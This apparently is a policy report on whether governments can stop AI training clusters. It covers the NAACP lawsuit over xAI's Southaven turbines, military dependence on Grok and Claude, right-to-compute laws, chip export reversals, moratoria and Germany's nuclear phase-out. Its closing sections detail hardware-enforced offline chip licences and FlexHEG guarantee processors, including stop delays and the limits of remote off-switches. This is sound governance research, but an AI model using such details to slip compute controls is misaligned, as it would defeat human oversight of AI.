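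The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued on 14 April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private parties enforce pollution law through "citizen suits". The NAACP alleged that the plant lacked permits and broke federal and state rules on emissions, pollution controls and monitoring. It asked the court to stop the turbines until the company had the permits and controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 6 May it also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case went on.

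The injunction matters far more than the penalties. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, the penalties for the original 27 turbines would be about $3.4 million a day, or roughly $100 million a month. At the rate in the Carnegie report, a site using 495 megawatts would bring in nearly $1 billion a month, so a company facing only the fine would have a strong financial reason to pay it and keep running the turbines.

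On 15 June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* calls this the first time that the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it. The department's national security argument, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), rests on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley called the continued operation of Grok, the company's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security" and said that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. Stanley also said that limits on energy or spare computing capacity would severely affect many of the tools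 that military and civilian staff use.

The department also attached a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who warned that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy".

But the department did not ask the judge to weigh any of this. It argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so the government may end a citizen suit for any reason, and a court may not review that reason. If that were right, the government could have dismissed the suit without a security argument.

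Chief District Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found that it could not end the suit. Congress had given officials one way to block a citizen suit, which was to bring and diligently pursue their own enforcement action, and the EPA had not brought one. Brown also called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). The government had already tried to appeal in September, before any ruling, and the appeals court had refused to pause the case. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) sets out the sequence.

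On 23 October the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection. A week later, Brown denied the company's own motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan and that citizen suits did not violate the Constitution. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked on 30 November for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss. Brown has not decided whether the company is liable, and had not ruled on the injunction when she issued the October orders.

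Meanwhile, the plant grew from 59 turbines in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), to 69 in October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state's exemption for temporary turbines lasts up to 12 months, but when the permanent turbines were late, the state let the company run some of the temporary ones for another five months. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that the company now says it will remove all 69 by July 2027. That is two years after the state first exempted them. The lawsuit has not stopped the turbines so far, and each new one has made an eventual shutdown more disruptive.

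The record fits ordinary agreement between the governments and the company better than it fits lock-in. To show that dismissal served federal policy, the Justice Department cited two presidential orders from January 2025, one on expanding energy supply and the other on American dominance in AI. Both predate the first turbine at Southaven by months. The state regulator also excused the turbines before the company installed them, when nothing yet depended on them. Neither government appears ever to have wanted operations stopped and then found itself too dependent on the plant to stop them. The EPA came closest to a retreat. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the agency said in January that such turbines needed permits, then backed the motion to dismiss in July. That could reflect dependence on Grok, or the administration may have been bringing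 the agency into line with its policy.

The case matters more because it could change who can decide to stop a cluster. If the government wins on appeal, private parties could bring a citizen suit only as long as the executive did not object, and the executive is the branch most likely to be using the cluster. In November, other developers, the companies behind two data centres in San Antonio, Texas, also told a court that citizen suits unconstitutionally take over executive power (Mehta, 2026, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*).

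### Military dependence

Stanley's declaration describes how the armed forces could become dependent on particular AI models, whatever the government's motives at Southaven. Stanley states that only four proprietary models can support national security work, and only three are suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. Stanley also states that the government version of Grok has features no other frontier model offers.

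If so, losing Grok would hurt, but the Pentagon would still have two other models for its most sensitive networks. How much it would hurt depends on how long a switch takes, and having other suppliers doesn't guarantee a quick one. The NAACP also asked for less than the loss of Grok. It wanted the unpermitted turbines off until the company had permits, and a trained model can run on other chips. An overseer could require a developer to keep enough capacity at a second site for the military's requests. Turning off the turbines could still delay later upgrades, which Stanley's declaration also mentions, but that is a smaller loss than a tool that stops working in the middle of a war.

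A dispute with Anthropic provides better evidence of military lock-in. In late February 2026, the company asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and contract talks broke down. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude immediately, and the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the agencies kept using it. The news outlet SAN reports that more than 100,000 people on top-secret government networks still had Claude after the order, and that the government reportedly used it for strikes on Iran.

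Here the government kept using the model after announcing that it wanted to stop. Replacing the model evidently took longer than ordering its removal, even though OpenAI agreed within hours to supply classified networks. Part of the reason may be legal, since a federal judge ruled in March that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation. But the continued use in the early weeks looks like real dependence. It arose from using the model for a fairly short time, without any government investment in a cluster.

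The same government seems to see the danger. The Southaven motion quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. A military that can move its work between suppliers can tolerate a regulator stopping one of them, but it would still have trouble with an order that stopped them all.

### Right-to-compute laws

A government can also limit its own freedom by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first state law to do this for computing in general. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, serves on the institute's board.

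The act requires government actions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe their rights to property and free expression. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It covers hardware as well as software, and it counts permits and conditions as government actions, so a state licence for training clusters would probably have to pass the test.

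The act would still allow some restrictions. Its list of compelling interests, which is not exhaustive, includes stopping fraud and abating nuisances from physical data centres, so noise and fumes like those at Southaven could justify a restriction. The dangers of a model in training are not on the list, although the preamble cites industry leaders' warnings of high risks to public safety. An official could argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, and a court might well agree. But it would be much harder to show that a stop was demonstrably necessary while the danger was still uncertain.

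This counts against the argument from option value, because Montana's test requires the overseer to prove that a stop is needed even if it can be undone. Reversibility would still help, because a two-week pause of one training run is easier to defend as the least restrictive measure than closing the whole site. The test therefore favours short, narrow stops, but the overseer must gather more evidence before any stop.

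The bill that became the act originally required the ability to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Legislators struck that requirement, though the title in the enrolled print still shows the deleted words. The remaining duty is to write a reasonable risk management policy. The operator may write it after putting the system into use, and a plan made under federal rules can satisfy the duty. The original requirement applied to AI that controls critical infrastructure, so there is no sign that it would have required a training cluster to have an off switch.

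At the time of these reports, few states had copied Montana's right-to-compute law in full. Arizona passed a much narrower law, which stops local governments from restricting what individuals do with computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported that lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills and that one in Idaho had failed in committee. Supporters present the laws partly as a way to win investment. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) argues that states that send a stable signal will compete better for projects and jobs.

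Montana's act binds only the state and its local governments, so it would not affect a federal licence or shutdown order. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal by majority vote. One New Hampshire proposal was a constitutional amendment, which would be much harder to undo. Such an amendment would constrain later legislators, who might know far more about the risks.

### Government stakes in AI companies

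If a government owns part of an AI company, an order to close the company's cluster also lowers the value of a public asset. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. A government with a 10% stake in a company of that value would lose $17.5 billion if a shutdown cut the share price by a tenth. But ownership may also give the government information and votes that a regulator lacks, which could help it quietly arrange a pause that no statute lets it order.

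The nearest American examples involve chips. In August 2025, the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The same month, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and later extended the arrangement to the more advanced H200 at 25%. Legal scholars cited by SAN think the payments may be unconstitutional, because only Congress can levy a charge on exports. Under the Nvidia deal, the Treasury earns more when Nvidia sells more of the hardware that export controls are meant to restrict. The amounts are small next to the federal budget, so if the deal influences policy, it is more likely because officials want to show that it was a success than because the government needs the money.

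### Borrowing and the financial system

The financial worry is that AI companies have become "too big to fail", meaning that governments would feel obliged to prevent their collapse because of the damage it would do. Stopping a cluster could start such a collapse if the developer then defaulted on its rent and interest. Its suppliers and lenders would lose money, and some of them may have borrowed too. An overseer that foresees this might not order the stop.

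The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers invest in AI developers, which spend the money on the suppliers' chips and services, so trouble at one company quickly reaches the others. The Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

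By then, share prices had fallen a long way. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. After another bad day on 4 December, the Nasdaq was only about half a percent lower than on 5 November.

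The fall is some evidence that markets can absorb bad news about AI, including political news, but it is a poor test of a shutdown because shareholders bore the losses and nobody had promised to repay them. An order that stopped clusters across the industry would cut the revenue that pays bondholders and landlords, and the losses would spread through the channels the Bank warned about. The Bank's warning also does not show that governments are unable to let clusters stop, since it concerns what might happen if profits disappoint, and no government was trying to stop the clusters.

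The financial harm from a shutdown depends largely on how many sites close and for how long. Closing a gigawatt site for three months would cost its owner nearly $6 billion in revenue, about 2% of what the largest cloud companies were due to borrow in 2026. That loss could ruin a weak company but seems unlikely to threaten the financial system, whereas a long shutdown of every large site could.

Even then, a government could stop the clusters and protect the banks by lending to institutions in trouble, as governments did in the 2008 crisis. Officials who expected to need such loans might hesitate to stop the clusters, because the loans would be expensive and unpopular. Still, financial exposure ties a government less tightly than military use does, because the government can cover a missed bond payment with money but cannot immediately buy a replacement for a model that soldiers are using.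 A stop with a known end date would require less of this support, since lenders could wait for the revenue to resume instead of writing off their loans.

### Where governments still act

American governments were willing to restrict data centres in 2026. New York halted construction of large ones for up to a year, and a Florida law reinforced local governments' right to refuse them. Officials faced little public pressure to hold back. A CBS News/YouGov poll found that more than twice as many Americans opposed a new data centre in their area as favoured one.

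Most of these measures concern unbuilt sites, or the price and paperwork of running a cluster. The two thresholds would lead us to expect this, because refusing a planned cluster disrupts very little. Governments that want clusters on better terms would also act this way, so the pattern does not prove that governments are locked in to existing clusters.

There are fewer examples at working sites. The company ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre, that the NAACP said had no permits. The company then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. So a permit dispute can change a site's power supply without closing the site.

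Mississippi's environmental regulator has treated SpaceXAI differently depending on what was at stake. In August 2026, the agency cited the company for starting construction of its Southaven data centre without the permits that protect rivers and streams from runoff, and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the company told investors the total could reach $6.1 million. That is about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on the data centre. After Brown's ruling on the turbines, the agency said that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. The company can pay the water penalty without switching anything off, but it would lose much of its power if it gave up the turbines before the permanent plant was ready.

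## Licences and permits that can be withdrawn

At Southaven, the end date on Mississippi's turbine exemption at least made officials decide again, although they let some of the turbines keep running.

Every licence needs a rule for what happens if the overseer does nothing. A standing licence stays in force until the overseer revokes it, while a term licence lapses on a fixed date unless the overseer renews it. Even with identical conditions, the two can produce very different results, because overseers are short of staff and evidence and often make no decision.

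### What happens when nobody decides

Suppose that a busy agency has a 20% chance each year of reaching a decision about any one licence. It has given a standing licence to a cluster that it would close if it ever reviewed the case. The chance that the cluster still has its licence after five years is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Now suppose that the agency issues one-year licences instead, and that one of them belongs to a harmless cluster. The agency would gladly renew it, but the cluster needs five decisions in a row to get through five renewals:

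0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The same agency is far too lenient in the first case and far too harsh in the second. In practice it would probably avoid the harsh result by renewing licences without reviewing them. The term licence would then protect the public little better than the standing one, so end dates help only if the overseer has the resources to do the reviews.

The default also affects who has to produce the evidence. An agency that wants to revoke a licence must build a case from information that the operator mostly holds, whereas an operator that wants to renew one must apply and show that it qualifies. In formal hearings under US administrative law, whoever proposes an order generally has the burden of proof. That is the agency in a revocation and the applicant in a licence application. If nobody can yet show whether a model is dangerous, a standing licence is likely to survive, while a term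 licence may lapse.

Operators take on more risk when their permits can be withdrawn. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix lost a standing US authorisation to receive chipmaking tools and must now get a licence every year. If a training cluster's equipment lasts five years and its operator faces a 10% chance of refusal at each annual renewal, the operator can expect 4.1 years of use. Unless it could sell or repurpose the chips, it would need about 22% more revenue in each month of operation to cover the same fixed costs. Some developers would decide not to build a cluster because of this risk.

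### What US law gives a licence holder

A federal agency that licensed clusters would normally have to follow the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general law on how US agencies make decisions. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must notify the holder in writing of the facts or conduct that may justify the action and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

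Under the same section, a licence for an ongoing activity does not expire until the agency has made a final decision on renewal, provided the holder applied properly and on time. A five-year licence therefore lasts seven years if the agency decides two years after the end date. This lets the harmless cluster in the example above keep running, but it does the same for the dangerous one, because the licence again continues if the agency does nothing. The applicant still has to make its case for renewal. If Congress wanted cluster licences to expire on time, it would have to write an exception or give the agency a deadline it could meet.

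A licence holder can use the chance to comply only if it has broken a rule. If a cluster has met every condition of its licence but tests show that its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon, the operator has nothing to correct, so the agency would need a separate power to revoke the licence because of danger alone. A better-drafted licence would make it a breach to continue training after a model fails a specified test. The operator could then comply by pausing the run, and would keep its licence. This would steer the agency towards a small stop that it can easily undo.

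Giving notice takes time, though. When the federal firearms and explosives bureau (ATF) revokes an explosives licence, its rule *Opportunity for compliance* gives the holder 15 days to respond. At 20 seconds a step, a training run like Meta's would complete another 64,800 steps in that time, and a gigawatt site would bring in about $1 billion. The developer could also copy the model's weights elsewhere. An agency that feared any of this would have to use the public safety exception and be ready to defend that decision in court.

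Holders of export licences lack these protections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted export controls from section 558, and the regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, to revoke a licence without notice. Chip exports are therefore a good case for studying what happens when a government can reverse its licensing decisions almost at will.

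### Two years of reversals on chip exports

Nvidia designed its H20 chip mainly for China and could sell it there without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, and $2.5 billion of sales that it could not ship that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

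The government relented within months. It began reviewing applications in July and made its revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia in August, but the trade had not resumed by late that month. Fortune (2025) reported that a few customers had licences by then, but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in its second quarter. According to Egypt Independent, Nvidia could not ship because officials had not yet published rules for the 15% payment. The lack of second-quarter sales may simply reflect timing, since Nvidia's own filing, quoted by Capital Brief, dates the licences to August, after the quarter had ended. But Nvidia also left the H20 out of its forecast for the following quarter, citing geopolitical issues.

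The more powerful H200 followed a similar course. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced a deal allowing its sale to China, according to JD Supra. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect. Officials would now consider each application for chips of this class on its merits, instead of presuming it should be refused. In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but hardly any had received chips.

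Nvidia's deliveries of licensed AI chips to China picked up in the autumn and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

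Either government could stop this trade alone, but both had to agree to restart it. Similarly, by the time a regulator restores a permission it has withdrawn, a supplier, a lender or another government may have made other commitments.

The government reversed its broader rules too. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies had until 15 May to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. BIS did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. Declining to enforce the rule was quick, but it left exporters unsure for 18 months which parts still mattered, including an older restriction that the rule had absorbed.

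### Chips that have already arrived

All these changes concerned future shipments, which an exporting government can control much more firmly than chips that have already left. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November for Beijing to let them in, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 has about the same raw processing power as the H100, so the stockpile would have nearly three-fifths of Abilene's computing power. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If Washington revoked every H200 licence, it would stop further shipments but have little practical means of getting these chips back.

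The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. CNA's source put the price of an eight-chip H200 server at about $900,000 on the unofficial Chinese market, three times what it was a year earlier. At the earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000 chips. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and it is unclear who owns most of the chips.

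In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips going to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, even if the companies themselves were elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule later absorbed this requirement. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. But it also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using chips they already had in other countries. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reads this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

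So BIS insisted on the rule for new shipments and spared the installed chips, which is consistent with the two thresholds. It also let those chips keep running until an official acts, a default that makes such leniency last. In November 2025, by contrast, BIS had suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, but only until 10 November 2026, so the restriction would return unless officials extended the pause (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

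Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H100s or H200s, less than a thousandth of Abilene's.

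The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered, which BIS cannot physically reach. If a data centre starts renting to such customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, for which the operator needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to watch for such changes after delivery.

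It can enforce the condition by withholding future shipments. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that plan to expand or whose chips are near the end of a five-year life, but less so, at least for a few years, for those with new chips and no plans to grow. Chips that needed a fresh digital licence to keep working would give the overseer more immediate control.

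Lawyers doubt the legal basis for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl, but it has not become law.

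BIS now also maintains that some of these rental arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the position contestable. WilmerHale describes the older requirement as narrower than the mockery suggests, applying to chips bought for a Chinese company or used mainly by one. Still, some operators relied on published advice and may now have to report themselves for violations. Reinterpreting an old rule gives an overseer power over existing clusters without new legislation, but it also makes the overseer's later assurances less credible. Developers that doubt those assurances will demand contracts or statutes that are harder to reverse.

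### Moratoria on building

A moratorium on construction withholds permission from everyone at once, before most of the money has been spent on the sites it blocks. Its default matters as much as a licence's but has the opposite effect. If nobody acts, an open-ended moratorium keeps blocking construction, while a fixed-term one expires and lifts the block.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. The moratorium would have no fixed end date and would last until Congress had passed laws that met a list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and protections for household electricity bills and the climate.

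A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, since no Congress can bind its successors. But repeal would need a majority in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress had a 20% chance of repealing it in any year, a moratorium that nearly everyone had come to regret would have a one-in-three chance of lasting another five years. Supporters may want repeal to be this hard, because it forces opponents of regulation to negotiate. But the moratorium might then stay in force even after the evidence changes.

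The bill would let working clusters keep running but stop construction already under way, leaving New Carlisle at little more than half its planned power. It would also bar upgrades at existing sites, without defining "upgrade". If replacing old chips with new ones counts, the bill would gradually shut down every AI cluster in the country as its equipment, which lasts about five years, wore out or became obsolete. The sponsors may not have intended this, since their summary, *Section by Section*, refers only to new projects.

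The bill's export provisions would prohibit sending chips for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, but each could end the ban on itself by passing such laws.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of this soon. The Associated Press judged that the bill would probably not advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The House version has 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

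States have moved faster. *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill* reports that at least 12 states and several municipalities were considering similar measures by March. New York's halt ends within a year unless the state extends it. Delay costs a developer much less before its chips arrive, so the halt is close to restorable if the developer's lenders will wait and it keeps its place in the queue for a grid connection. But if the state writes no new rules during the year, construction resumes on the old terms.

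### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Few governments have withdrawn permission from a whole industry of expensive working plants. Germany took more than 20 years to do so with nuclear power. The reactors' operating licences originally had no end date. In 2002, after negotiations with the utilities, parliament capped the electricity each reactor could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. A new government extended those lives in late 2010, by eight years for the older reactors and 14 for the newer ones.

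The extension lasted only months. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government had the seven oldest reactors switched off for three months. That summer parliament cancelled the extension, withdrew permission from eight reactors immediately and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

The utilities sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law. It ruled that the state had not expropriated the companies, because it had not acquired their property, and that parliament could take back the extra years it had granted in 2010. But the court required compensation for electricity promised in 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce in their own plants before the new closing dates. It also required compensation for money that utilities had invested because of the extension, between 28 October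 2010, when the lower house voted for it, and 16 March 2011.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, which the court found inadequate in 2020. In March 2021 the government and the utilities finally agreed on about €2.43 billion:

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Within months, Germany could withdraw permission to run its nuclear reactors, but it took ten years to settle the compensation. The sum was fairly modest for a national industry, because the owners had years of notice for most reactors and the court did not make the state pay for everything they had hoped to earn. An American court would apply different rules, asking whether the government had "taken" the property. The German judgment still suggests that an overseer can keep withdrawal affordable by being careful about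 what it promises, because companies start investing on the strength of a promise as soon as they have it.

The state of Hesse ordered RWE's Biblis nuclear plant to shut down in March 2011 without first hearing the company, and administrative courts later ruled the order unlawful, partly for that reason. An American agency that skipped the notice required by section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act without a good enough reason would risk a similar ruling.

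The reactor closures were much harder to reverse than the law that required them. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their closing date. It did not reopen the three that had closed at the end of 2021. Keeping a plant running required amending a statute, but reopening one would have required finding staff and fuel and, before long, reversing the early dismantling work.

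A training cluster's equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a reactor does. Germany gave its last reactors 11 years' notice, which is more than two lifetimes for AI chips. On the earlier assumptions, withdrawing permission from a $38 billion cluster after one year would leave $20.8 billion of equipment value unrecovered. After five years the equipment would have no book value, and about $8 billion would remain in the building and utility works. An overseer that timed its licences to end when the chips needed replacing would therefore face much smaller claims than Germany did. But a developer could train several generations of models in the five years before the first renewal.

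Regulators could deal with this by issuing separate licences, with a long term for the site and a short one for large training runs. A cluster barred from training the largest models can still serve customers, and its chips can be sold and moved, whereas a reactor barred from producing power is useless to its owner. The owner of a cluster therefore loses less when its training licence is withdrawn. But unless export controls prevent the sale of the chips, training may resume in another country.

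## Licences enforced by the chips themselves

Export controls are much weaker once a chip reaches its buyer. An offline licence is a signed digital permission that lets a chip do a limited amount of work before it needs a new one. Requiring these licences would extend control over the chip's whole working life. An authority could stop a cluster by issuing no more licences and restart it by issuing them again. In principle, this is one of the easiest controls to reverse because nobody would have to move, unplug or damage anything, but restarting the cluster would still require somebody able and willing to sign new licences.

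### How an offline licence works

Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp, each with colleagues, proposed offline licensing in two reports in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The design works as follows:

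1. The authority writes a small file that identifies one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so the number of cycles measures how long the chip has worked.
2. The authority signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
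3. The operator loads the file onto the chip. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts them down as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stops computing.

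The licence is "offline" because the file can travel by any route, including on a storage drive that somebody carries into the building. Ansari describes a variant from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. Without licences, Abilene would have the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, and a three-month training run would take 25 years.

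Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and each would need its own licence. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block would generate a random number for the authority to sign, which ties the licence to a single use. The chips would therefore have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which Petrie expects to worry operators that isolate their clusters from outside networks, as Anthropic now does for its sensitive models.

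### How long a stop takes

A chip that has just loaded a licence can use all of it before it stops, and then any others the operator holds in reserve. Petrie's firmware design allows for a reserve, so that a late renewal does not interrupt work. Suppose that each licence allows A cycles, the chip runs at f cycles a second and the operator has k unused licences. If the chip works continuously, the longest time between the authority's decision and the actual stop is

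(k + 1) × A / f

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed speed of two billion cycles a second, and with no reserve, this gives

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

A training run like Meta's would complete another 25,000 steps in that time. With three licences in reserve, the delay rises to 23 days. The authority can limit the reserve by asking for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A chip that works only half the time takes twice as long to use up its allowance, so the authority would need chips with a secure clock if it wanted them to stop by a fixed date.

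Smaller allowances make stops faster. With one-hour licences, a site with 400,000 chips (about the number planned for Abilene) would need 9.6 million licences a day, compared with about 69,000 with the allowance in Petrie's example. Software could probably issue that many. But if the authority's computers failed for more than an hour, the whole site would stop.

No choice of allowance avoids this problem, because the chip receives no licence whether the authority refuses one or there is an outage. If a cluster can always run for a week without contact, its chips must always hold at least a week's allowance, so they can keep training for a week after the authority decides to stop them. A separate "stop" command would not help against an unwilling owner, who controls what information reaches the chip. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees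 for AI Compute*, consider a licence that lapses the only reliable remote off-switch.

The stop itself should do little damage, because an operator that tracks its chips' allowances can save a checkpoint before the first one runs out and resume training from it once the authority signs new licences.

### Rules that a secure processor could enforce

A licence of this kind covers everything a chip does, so withholding it stops customer services as well as training. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" could verify claims about the chip's work for outsiders without revealing the details, or it could block work that breaks a rule.

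Processors could enforce a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They could also require safety tests at regular intervals and block further training if the model fails. They could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run it, or stop working without proof that they are in a permitted place.

To enforce a cap on training, thousands of chips have to count their combined operations without counting any twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, solve this by attaching to the data a list of how many operations each chip contributed.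 The list that returns to A shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes the chips normally exchange.

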